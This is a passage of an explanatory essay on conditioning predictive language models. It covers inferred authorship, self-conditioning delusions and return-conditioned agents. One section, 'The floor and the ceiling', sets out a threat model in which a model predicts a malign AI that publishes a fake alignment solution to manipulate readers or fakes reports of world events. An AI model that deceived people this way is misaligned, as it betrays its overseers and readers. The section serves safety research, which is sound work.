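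An unusual text might also be a prompt. Training data contain prompts, and if a text is improbable enough, the best explanation may be that someone wrote it to get an answer out of a model. A model that infers this could continue the prompt instead of answering it. One remedy would be to train a second model to tell prompts from real documents and use only prompts that it classifies as real. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Anyone given its factors can check them by multiplying, but a user who doesn't know them can't put them in a prompt.

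They place more hope in a model that can recognise a prompt and still predict what would have followed if the text had really appeared in its training data. They expect developers to solve this problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends prompts is of little use. Instruction tuning has largely solved it for everyday requests.

### When the likeliest expert is a machine

The same strong chess game should lead a predictor to infer different players at different times, because who can play that well changes. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, in 1990 the best explanation of an exceptionally strong game was that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer.

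Mathematics is undergoing a similar change. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Those problems had known answers, but AI models soon moved on to open ones. One example is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space one needs to turn a needle in many directions and has versions for different dimensions and number systems. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the standard three-dimensional version, which *Quanta* reported in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 included AI-written papers offering proofs in two other settings, one of them four-dimensional. A document that opens by promising a proof in four dimensions is now much more likely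 to involve an AI than it was two years ago.

The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge any use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. That month, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

These figures count disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* explains that its researchers find them by having AI models read the full text of preprints that mention AI. Actual use is probably higher. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to others, but hesitate to mention it in a paper for fear that colleagues will judge them. In science more broadly, Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that researchers at Peking University analysed more than 75,000 papers. Only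 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, about one in 40 of those in which the researchers suspected it. Some of the rise in mathematics could therefore come from a greater willingness to disclose. Most of the preprints that acknowledge AI don't credit it with a substantial contribution, so the figures don't mean that AI wrote a quarter of August's preprints.

The arrival of AI authors helps someone who wants a breakthrough by adding real ones, but hinders them by adding worthless papers. Suppose the collection of a million documents gains five real breakthroughs by AI systems, half of which have the header, and 10,000 worthless AI-written papers, 2% of which have it. The headed documents then include 3 real breakthroughs on average, out of 263. The chance that a headed document is a real breakthrough rises slightly, from 0.8% to 1.1%, and AI systems wrote five-sixths of the real ones.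 If the worthless papers were less common, the chance would rise much further.

The model can use these facts only if they are in its training data or its prompt. A model trained on text from before 2025 might still attribute a new proof to a person. Hubinger and colleagues offer one sample as evidence that models had already begun to infer AI authorship by then. They gave text-davinci-002, another version of GPT-3.5, the heading "The future of AI". It wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse that ended by saying the author was an AI writer. When they asked for the author's name straight after the heading, it answered "Sophia".

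The article's style may have shifted the model's guess, as they suggest. But they also mention that bylines at the end of an article may be typical of AI-written text, and that this model's training as an assistant may have made it more inclined to call itself an AI. One sample can't separate these explanations, and they got different output when they later tried to reproduce it.

### The floor and the ceiling

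The user might want an AI author, particularly if a program can check the answer, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about the AI's motives. Suppose a user asks for a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated one year from now. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce one so soon. A powerful AI with harmful goals might publish an apparent solution to manipulate its readers. If the model assigns a higher probability to that than to human success, its best prediction is the manipulative text.

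This can happen even if the model isn't very powerful and its training data contains no examples of such an AI. The model only has to represent the possibility of such an AI, as people do when they write about one. A weaker model would imitate the AI badly, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that even a poor imitation could be dangerous. They compare relying on such a model to trusting a human researcher who was trying hard to act as a malign superintelligence would.

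A user might try to rule out dangerous AIs by describing a world without them. One suggestion is to describe a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to keep working. Such a war would make it less likely that anyone builds a dangerous AI later, but describing it can't rule out an AI that already exists and has faked the reports of the war. In the worst case, such an AI can fake anything the user describes, so no description can reduce the probability that the source is a dangerous AI below the probability that one already exists.

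Let *p* be the probability, according to the model, that such an AI exists and would produce the text in the prompt, and *q* the probability that the text would arise without one. Then

P(AI behind the text | prompt) = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

If *p* is one in 10,000, a text with a *q* of one in 100 carries a risk of about 1%. At a *q* of one in 10,000 the risk is 50%, and at one in a million it is 99%. Each improbable detail that the user adds lowers *q*, but *p* stays the same if the AI can fake all the details. The risk depends on the model's estimates of these probabilities, which may differ from the user's. A model that has learned a lot about international politics might assign a much lower probability to a nuclear war than the user does.

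One way to lower the floor is to train a model only on text from the past, when powerful AI was less likely to exist. A model trained only on text from before 1990 would presumably attribute a brilliant chess game to people. But this restriction excludes a great deal of training data, including whatever researchers have learned since.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning can't safely elicit abilities beyond those of any conceivable group of humans, because the model would have to predict that something else did the work. They also advise against asking for more than the model can do, since this makes an AI author more likely without improving the answer. To avoid this, they suggest writing a series of prompts that describe less and less likely achievements, measuring the quality of the answers, and stopping when it no longer improves.

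There are two reasons to doubt how far this argument applies. First, its most pessimistic version assumes that the AI would fake exactly what the user will ask for. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI is less likely to do so, the floor falls in proportion. An AI could easily guess that someone will ask for a solution to the alignment problem, but would be much less likely to guess a long, specific prompt about a lemma in topology. Second, the argument depends on how a model weighs explanations with probabilities like one in a million, and real models already depart from Bayesian predictions in much simpler tests. The three GPT-3.5 samples don't measure these weights.

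The evidence from 2026 makes an AI author more probable but less sinister. When AI proofs were rare, a machine-written breakthrough might have required an exotic explanation. Now the explanation could simply be that a mathematician used a commercial AI system. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated something like this when they suggested describing worlds in which any advanced AI is likely to be safe. They also warned that asking a predictive model to predict an AI system is highly unsafe. Most people now use language models this way, through an assistant whose character developers have shaped by further training. That training gives the model far more evidence about which AI it is predicting than a bare heading does, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI is trustworthy.

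### More observations, or a more advanced field

More evidence that a document is genuine would make fiction and parody less likely explanations for it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing the model the same textbook on several dates other than 1 April, along with detailed technical reviews, news reports from reliable sources, and cryptographically signed statements from researchers who have checked it. Labels recording each document's source could also help. In the million-document example, evidence favouring the real author by 120 to 1 would be enough to reach even odds, which seems achievable.

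But the user has to make this evidence up. A novelist can invent a news report as easily as the user can, so an invented report is only slight evidence for the real author over a novelist. A valid signature from a well-known researcher would be much better evidence, but the user can't produce one without that researcher's key. The user can leave out whatever is hard to fake, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because the model may detect that only those things are missing.

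More observations can also make an AI author relatively more likely. If a real breakthrough has a 50% chance of leading to a certain news report, and an AI that fakes breakthroughs would certainly fake the report too, adding the report doubles the odds of a fake relative to a real breakthrough. So the same evidence that rules out a joke can move the prompt closer to the floor.

A different approach is to make the achievement less surprising. The user could ask for a document from 2050, by which time researchers may have made the discovery. But a model trained only on text from the past may treat the document as something written in the present, and a present-day text dated 2050 is most likely fiction.

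Hubinger and colleagues tentatively think that GPT-3.5 mostly did this. Even when they told it to write from the future, it tended to use "today" to mean the real present. They also gave text-davinci-002 excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100. It also accepted an article about midterm elections dated to years without any, and one about snow in New York in July. The model seems to have been poor at judging authenticity, so its rejections are weak evidence that it considered text from the future fictional.

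Developers could teach a model to make real forecasts by training it on documents in date order, so that it always has to predict text written later than anything it has seen. This training mostly rewards forecasts over short intervals, and the ability may not extend to decades. A real forecast of 2050 would also include whatever AI systems the model expects to exist by then, so the user would no longer get fiction, but the predicted text would be more likely to have an AI author.

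If the model predicts a counterfactual present instead, an alignment breakthrough may look so improbable that it must have a strange cause. Hubinger and colleagues reply in a footnote that the model could infer that alignment research is further along in the world of the prompt than in ours. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to the field being that advanced, and such a field would produce the solution one time in ten. The solution then has a probability of at least one in 10,000, even if the problem looks hopeless given the actual state of the field. Stranger explanations that are much less probable than this would therefore get little weight.

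This reply uses the rule about rare events to help the user, since an advanced field may be the least improbable route to a solution. A user could make that inference more likely by describing the earlier discoveries that would have led to the solution. A model that has learned in detail how far the field has actually got may still assign the story a low probability. Hubinger and colleagues suggest removing the contradicting information from the training data, but add that this works only if the model does not simply learn to predict the filter.

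## When the model treats its own output as evidence

A model's own output can mislead it about who wrote the text, just as a prompt can, because a base model conditions on words it has sampled exactly as it would on words a person wrote. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this leads to auto-suggestive delusions, in which a model treats its own output as evidence about facts it never observed.

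### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example is a game in which the player opens one of two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Suppose a model learns from records of the expert's games, which list which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

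This model predicts the expert perfectly well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once it sees the expert open box 1, it infers that the prize is there:

P(prize in box 1 | opens box 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

It therefore predicts with certainty that the expert will find the prize, and is always right.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it samples a box from its own prediction and happens to get box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it then predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1 and that it will win. It would have made the same prediction about box 2 if it had sampled that box instead.

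The location of the prize is a confounder here, because it determines both the expert's choice and what the expert finds. It has no influence on a choice that the model makes at random, so the choice is no more informative than a pressure gauge that someone has moved by hand. Treating it as an intervention gives

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

P(finds the prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

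These answers depend on the causal graph. If a host put the prize into whichever box the player chose, choosing box 1 would put the prize there, and the probability would be 1 even under an intervention. The records of the expert's games would look the same in both cases, so those records alone aren't enough to determine the effect of the model's own choice.

### Five arms, twenty rounds

In the box game, the model wins half the time whatever probabilities it assigns afterwards. False certainty does more harm when the model has to keep choosing. Ortega and colleagues describe a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. An expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator has these probabilities but not the identity of the best arm. In each round,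 it predicts what the expert would do next and samples an arm from that prediction.

Suppose the imitator starts by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss is evidence against arm 3 being the best arm, by 3 to 1, because the other arms lose three times as often as the best one. But the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when it isn't, so an imitator that treats its own pull as the expert's counts the pull as evidence for arm 3, by 6 to 1. Together, the pull and the loss favour arm 3 by 2 to 1, which raises the probability that it is the best arm from 20% to 33%. An imitator that treats the pull as an intervention counts only the loss, which lowers the probability to 8%.

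An imitator that conditions on its own pulls therefore becomes more confident in an arm every time it pulls it, even when the pull loses. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 rounds for each method. The conditioning imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one of those, it pulled the same arm 19 times and won only five of the 20 rounds. The intervening imitator tried more arms, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly pulling the best one. Three runs are too few to show how often conditioning goes wrong.

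The intervening imitator uses Thompson sampling, a standard method. It picks a guess about the best arm at random, weighted by each guess's current probability. It then acts as the expert would if that guess were true, and learns only from the reward.

### A language model reading its own words

To apply this to text, suppose the user writes a word x₁, the model samples x₂, and the user adds x₃. Let θ stand for whatever the author of such a text would know or intend that the words don't state. A model that reads all three words as an author's weights each possible θ by

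P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The model chose x₂ without access to θ, so the correct weights leave out the factor for x₂:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The word x₂ still appears in the last factor because it is part of the text and the user may be replying to it, but it isn't evidence about θ.

Take the model that guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a paper. Suppose that ten names are equally likely and that people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time (both numbers are invented). After writing "Maxwell", the model should still give that name a probability of 10%. If it treats the name as if a person had written it, the model raises the probability to 95% and may go on to describe Maxwell's other work.

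A model can be right to condition on its own words. A perfect predictor that samples one token at a time, conditioning on all the text so far, draws from exactly the distribution of texts it learned. One sample in ten would name Maxwell and stay consistent about it, as a person's text would, which is what the user wants for fiction. Conditioning this way becomes an error when someone relies on the text for facts that the model's choice of words didn't affect, such as who wrote the paper.

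The model's estimate of the author's skill can go wrong in a similar way. A perfect predictor's estimate moves up and down as it writes, with no tendency to fall, but the estimate can drift downwards if the model can't do the expert's work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts make errors in 1% of the steps of a proof, novices in 20%, and the model in 10% when it imitates an expert. If the model initially assigns a 90% probability to the author being an expert, and recognises errors when it reads them, its first error lowers that to 31%. Over a long proof, its errors lower the estimate more than its correct steps raise it, so it will usually end up continuing as a novice. The model's lack of ability has then led to a wrong inference about the author, and the two are hard to tell apart in the finished proof.

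Ortega and colleagues say that the effect is small when the observations are informative about θ. If the prompt includes the first page of the paper, the model gains no information by writing the author's name. If the best arm paid out 99% of the time and the others 1%, a single loss would count 99 to 1 against an arm and outweigh the 6 to 1 in its favour. They expect the worst results when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more. They illustrate this with an imaginary fast-food assistant that keeps offering cheeseburgers to a customer who has said twice that the menu is tacos. The example isn't ideal, since the customer's corrections seem informative enough.

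### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A model can learn to treat its own actions as interventions if an expert who knows the hidden facts takes part in training. Ortega and colleagues combine factual and counterfactual teaching. In factual teaching, the model predicts what will happen next in the world and is trained with log loss on what actually happens. In counterfactual teaching, the model predicts what the expert would do, samples its own action from that prediction, and continues from there. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the model is trained with log loss on this answer. The expert's action does not otherwise affect the rest of the interaction.

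A model might pull arm 3 of the slot machine several times while an expert who knows that arm 1 is best keeps recommending arm 1. Over many games with different best arms, the model's past pulls don't help predict the expert's advice, and only the rewards help. A sufficiently flexible, fully trained model will therefore predict P(next action | do(past actions), past observations).

Recordings of an expert can't replace the expert. Suppose a recording starts with the expert pulling arm 1, but the model samples arm 3. The recording doesn't show what reward arm 3 would have given or what the expert would have advised next. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 3 doesn't help, because a different arm was probably best in that game. Adding more recordings doesn't fix this, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem. Most of the text that base models learn from is a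 recording in this sense, since its authors aren't there to say how they would have continued after the model's own words.

The model also has to distinguish words it wrote from the same words written by someone else. A sequence of three yes-or-no symbols has 8 possible histories, but 64 if each symbol could have come from either of two sources. In a chat, the markers between user and assistant turns identify the source, but the model still has to learn to use this information.

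### Planning as if a weaker player will take over

A model can also be wrong about its own future choices. Douglas and colleagues define predictor-policy incoherence as choosing an action as if a weaker agent would make the later choices. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds, which always wins. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence always loses.

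Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Of those who open with a diamond, only one in four chooses two more and wins. Of those who open with a heart, half win. Among the winners, therefore,

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

If someone asks this model to play a winning game, it opens with a heart two times in three. That accurately predicts how random players who won had opened, but it is a poor choice for the model. If the model opens with a diamond, conditioning on winning makes it choose two more, because every winner who opened with a diamond did so, and it wins every time. It usually avoids that opening because random players who started with a diamond usually failed to choose two more. Overall, the conditioned model wins two-thirds of its games, compared with three-eighths for the random players.

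Douglas and colleagues conclude that simulated agents will sometimes avoid plans that need several good moves in a row. Similarly, a model asked for a valid proof might avoid an approach that most authors fail to complete, even if the model could have completed it. Neither this fault nor auto-suggestive delusion comes from poor prediction, so a larger model trained on more of the same data would still have both.

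### Retraining on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining can remove both faults. For predictor-policy incoherence, the conditioned model plays many games, and developers train it on the ones it won, then repeat the process. In the card game, each round doubles the odds of a diamond opening, because the model now always wins after a diamond but wins only half the time after a heart:

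| Rounds of retraining | Games opened with a diamond | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |

They prove that this process leads to an optimal strategy in the limit, provided that:

- the game has a fixed length and finitely many states and actions;
- the player can see the current state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the chosen action;
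- the only reward is a win or a loss at the end;
- the original players had some chance of taking every action in every state;
- each round of training reproduces the winning games' probabilities exactly.

The condition on the original players matters most for eliciting unusual ability, because retraining can't introduce a move that none of them would have made.

To correct its delusions, the model has to act in a real environment where the hidden facts don't depend on its action, and then train on the results the environment produces. When it plays the box game itself, it finds a frog half the time, so after retraining it correctly predicts a 1/2 chance of the prize. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's unchecked text goes back into its training data, that text will only confirm the model's delusions.

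Douglas and colleagues tested this remedy on a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions in the code never changed and the last five were random. A small transformer learned from experts who knew the whole code, so they never needed to flip a switch twice. It could learn the first ten positions but not the rest. After flipping the last switches, it still predicted that the lock would open. Its delusion score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the correct ones, was 1.3863, the score a model would get if it assigned success a probability of 1 when the true probability was 1/4.

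Retraining the model on its own attempts reduced the score to 0.1773, but the model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. It had largely stopped predicting success without getting much better at finding the code. The expert records still helped, since a model trained only on random attempts opened the lock 0.05% of the time.

One experiment on predictor-policy incoherence used a Decision Transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. This return-conditioned model takes the desired score as an input and predicts the actions that went with such scores. It was conditioned on victory and played against a random opponent, with a draw counting as half a win. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Its score when moving second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the retraining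 games.

In the games, the model played better after retraining, but not quite for the stated reason, because it did not become measurably more coherent. Incoherence should show up as a gap between how the model plays when conditioned on victory and how it plays otherwise. For games in which it moved first, this gap fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit. Reinforcement learning also trains language models on their own output, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this is one reason it makes them more capable. Their experiments with small models and simple games don't test that.

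### Do language models stick to what they have said?

Early evidence came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, in which Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about whether certain numbers were prime, whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", were often wrong, and then made up a justification. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime on the grounds that it equals 13 × 745. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims when asked about them in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

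One would expect this from a model that reads its own "No" as a person's, because someone who denies that a number is prime usually has a factor in mind. But all the claims Zhang and colleagues extracted were false, so a model that tended to reject any claim would also have seemed to recognise its mistakes. Asking the models to think step by step prevented many of the wrong answers. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong responses contained a false claim that it could reject separately.

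A later experiment tests more directly whether a model treats its own answer as evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx", and sometimes adding advice from an imaginary second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden. Showing the answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, though Gemma had produced that answer from the same question and knowledge. A model that treated the answer as an intervention would have been no more confident.

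When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and presented a wrong answer as Gemma's own, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying.

The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer about as often as when the answer was hidden. So Gemma distinguished its own words from another model's, but gave its own more weight. Under the theory it should do the reverse, because only the other model's answer could be new evidence. They attribute this to a drive for self-consistency, but it could also come from predicting dialogue, in which people usually stand by an answer unless they hear something new. When Gemma's answer was hidden, advice against it moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would, so Gemma wasn't stubborn in general.

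A model may also take its past errors as evidence of how reliable the author is. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. In each turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total. The researchers edited the record of the model's earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. They counted a later turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even to a wrong total. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free record, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a drift towards a personality that makes errors.

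That closely matches the invented example of the expert's proof, since a wrong total doesn't make the next addition harder. But they didn't test the same errors attributed to someone else, so they don't show that models treat their own errors differently from other bad examples. The effect may also depend on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only goes up by one each turn stays correct where the running total fails.

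When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before each answer, errors in the record no longer made them less accurate. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim to succeed rather than produce a likely continuation, or that earlier turns influenced the models less because their earlier reasoning had been deleted. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and removing the history also helped models that don't reason. Reasoning probably doesn't solve the problem completely, because Kumaran and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also favoured its own earlier answers when it could see them.

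*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models are worse at correcting an error in their own output than the same error presented by someone else. It puts the average size of this "blind spot" at 64.5%. The study tested 14 open-source models without reasoning training, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which recommends having a model check its work in a new session. Inserting a word that signals a correction into the model's output shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often fix the error but didn't do so unprompted. The suggested explanation is that their training data contained few examples of authors correcting themselves. Counterfactual teaching would supply such examples, because the expert has to continue from the model's mistakes.

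The problem also occurs in ordinary conversations with a more recent model. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 continue 150 real conversations. An AI judge found that something in an earlier assistant reply had misled the model in 14.3% of its turns. In an example from conversations with other models, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for another, and the new code wrongly kept a setting from the old. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge no longer found the problem in any of the 96 retested turns. Length alone therefore wasn't the cause, but this result is otherwise to be expected, since an error can hardly carry over from a reply that has been removed.

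In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it. It hadn't written the original replies either, since they came from the recorded conversations. The model seems to take whatever appears in the assistant's turns as its own. Models were less accurate on maths problems spread over several turns than on the same problems given all at once, and removing the assistant's replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

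Errors can also compound within a single answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long factual answers claim by claim. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one, which implies rates of about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model therefore makes fewer unsupported claims in both situations, so Chakrabarti's statement that "Bigger language models are less reliable" is misleading, even though one error is a stronger sign of another in the larger model.

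Some of this clustering may occur simply because an answer can contain a run of obscure facts that the model would get wrong anyway. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti used a second model, usually a larger one, to make the first less likely to choose words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. Doing this after an unsupported claim, and only until the next claim began, prevented 21–60% of the errors that would have followed. This is better evidence that errors compound, but the second model may also have helped by contributing knowledge.

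A model can make the first error even when it gives substantial probability to the right answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes such cases. If the model then treats its wrong answer as evidence, it can end up giving that answer a higher probability than it did before it wrote anything.

### Can passive data teach cause and effect?

The difficulty with recordings is part of a wider dispute over whether a model can learn about causes without acting. Sceptics argue that passive data contains only correlations. Some of these correlations fail as soon as someone acts on them, and more data of the same kind doesn't reveal which. Others usually reply that text, unlike most passive data, includes reports of experiments and explicit statements about what causes what, and that people also learn most of their science by reading.

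Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that a model can learn from passive data how to find causes by experimenting. They trained an agent to imitate an expert in a world of five variables whose causal connections changed between episodes. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one of them as large as possible. In the training episodes, variable D never affected variable E. When they tested the agent in worlds where D was a major cause of E, it discovered the connection through its own experiments and used it to reach nearly the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules based on correlation.

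The agent had to be able to intervene during the test, not just observe. Lampinen and colleagues also found that Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could apply such strategies to new cases if its prompt included worked examples with explanations.

Their result is compatible with that of Ortega and colleagues because their own expert had no private information. It began each episode by experimenting, so the agent saw everything that the expert's later choices depended on. The expert with the boxes, by contrast, knew where the prize was before the recording started. Some text includes the evidence behind the writer's choices, and some leaves it out. Someone who looks up a paper and then names its author usually writes down only the name, and a model trained on such text learns to give a name without looking anything up. If the text included the search, the model would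 learn to search first, and the name it wrote would then depend on something it had observed.

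## Experiments that condition on a good outcome

Recorded games test conditioning more cleanly than text does, because each record comes with a true score. If asking for a good outcome reliably produced good work, it should do so in these games.

### Predicting actions from final scores

The best-known return-conditioned model is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). Chen and colleagues wrote each recorded game as a repeating sequence of three items: the return-to-go (the points the player went on to score from that moment), the state of the game, and the player's action. They trained a transformer to predict each action from the items before it. To have the model play, the user enters a target return, and after each move the program subtracts the points just scored from it. Chen and colleagues compare the target to a prompt that selects which "skill" to query.

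Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote out what such a model learns from unlimited data:

P(action | state, return) = P(action | state) × P(return | state, action) / P(return | state)

The model starts from the recorded players' habits and gives more weight to actions that often preceded the requested return, using a formula that has no term for skill.

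Conditioning on a good outcome can still work very well. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a player must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random players succeeded 3.1% of the time. A model trained on 10,000 of their games and conditioned on success succeeded 94.6% of the time, and imitating only the successful games worked about as well (95.1%). Across a set of simulated robot tasks, the Decision Transformer scored about the same as a model that imitated the best tenth of the data (56.1 against 56.7). With less data, conditioning did better, since the model could also learn from the poor games. On the Atari game Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and the best imitator scored 138.9, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score.

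The model also relied heavily on the record of earlier moves. Without it, the score on Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that this record may let the model identify which player's policy produced the actions, which would be a form of inferring the latent author. They didn't test this explanation against other ways the model might use the record.

### A losing gamble among the winners

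Most of these tasks involve little or no chance. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how conditioning on a good outcome can fail when chance affects the outcome. In their smallest example, a player chooses once among three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, averaging −2.5. The other gamble averages −5 and never gives exactly 1. The records come from a player who picks each action a third of the time.

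Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. Among the records with that return, the share that took the first gamble is

P(gamble | return = 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 1/3

The model therefore plays safe two-thirds of the time and gambles one-third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. That is better than the recorded player's average of about −2.17, but always taking the safe action would have earned 1.

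More data can't help, because the model already correctly predicts what players who got 1 did. The records of those players include every gamble that won 1 and none that lost 6. When the model takes the gamble, it loses 6 half the time.

### When a model can reach a goal reliably

Paster and colleagues turned this into a theorem. A model reaches a goal every time only if the games that reached the goal show the same environment as all the other games, with no more than the usual luck. More exactly, let τ be the record of a game, I(τ) the feature of it that the user specifies, such as the return, and *z* the value the user asks for. Let *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ be the state and action at step *t*. The conditioned model always achieves *z* if and only if, at every step,

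P(*s*ₜ | *s*₀, *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ₋₁) = P(*s*ₜ | *s*₀, *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, I(τ) = *z*)

The probabilities are those in the training data. The theorem assumes that the goal sometimes occurs in that data, that the model reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly, and that it receives the whole history as input. An earlier version of the theorem gave the model only the current state, and Paster and colleagues corrected it after other researchers found a counterexample.

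For the gamble, the left side gives a 1/2 chance of winning. The right side gives a probability of 1, because every gamble that returned 1 was a winning one. The action and luck both cause the return, so a high return is evidence about both, but the model can set only the action.

### Averaging out the luck

ESPER, Paster and colleagues' remedy, replaces each game's return with the average return of similar games. It has three phases:

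1. A network sorts the recorded games into groups. Training rewards it if the group helps to predict the player's actions, and penalises it if the group helps a second network predict what the environment does next.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each group.
3. A return-conditioned model trains on the records as before, but with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling example, a good grouping puts all games with the same action together, whether the player won or lost. The group averages are then 1, −2.5 and −5, so only the safe action matches a request for 1.

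Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this example and two larger games. In their version of Connect Four, a near-perfect opponent sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half the recorded games come from a strong player and half from one who only stacks pieces on the right. In their version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the player wins by making a 128 tile. They also tested Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns a cautious estimate of the average return after each action. The best possible average return is 1 in all three games.

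| Game | Decision Transformer | ESPER | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The gambling result is close to the predicted −0.17, given a standard deviation of 0.24 across three runs. The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is doubtful. Paster and colleagues write that return conditioning achieved at most 0.2, but a simpler network in their appendix scored 0.24. ESPER did better in either case, but it is unclear by how much. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps did not improve ordinary return conditioning, as the theory predicts.

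ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its opposing training objectives can be unstable. When outcomes don't depend on chance, it has nothing to average out. On nine nearly deterministic robot tasks, it scored 64 on average, against 63 for the Decision Transformer.

### How much luck is too much

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return conditioning comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

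- The requested return occurs reasonably often in the data, from every starting position.
- The environment is nearly deterministic.
- The target falls by exactly the points scored after each move.

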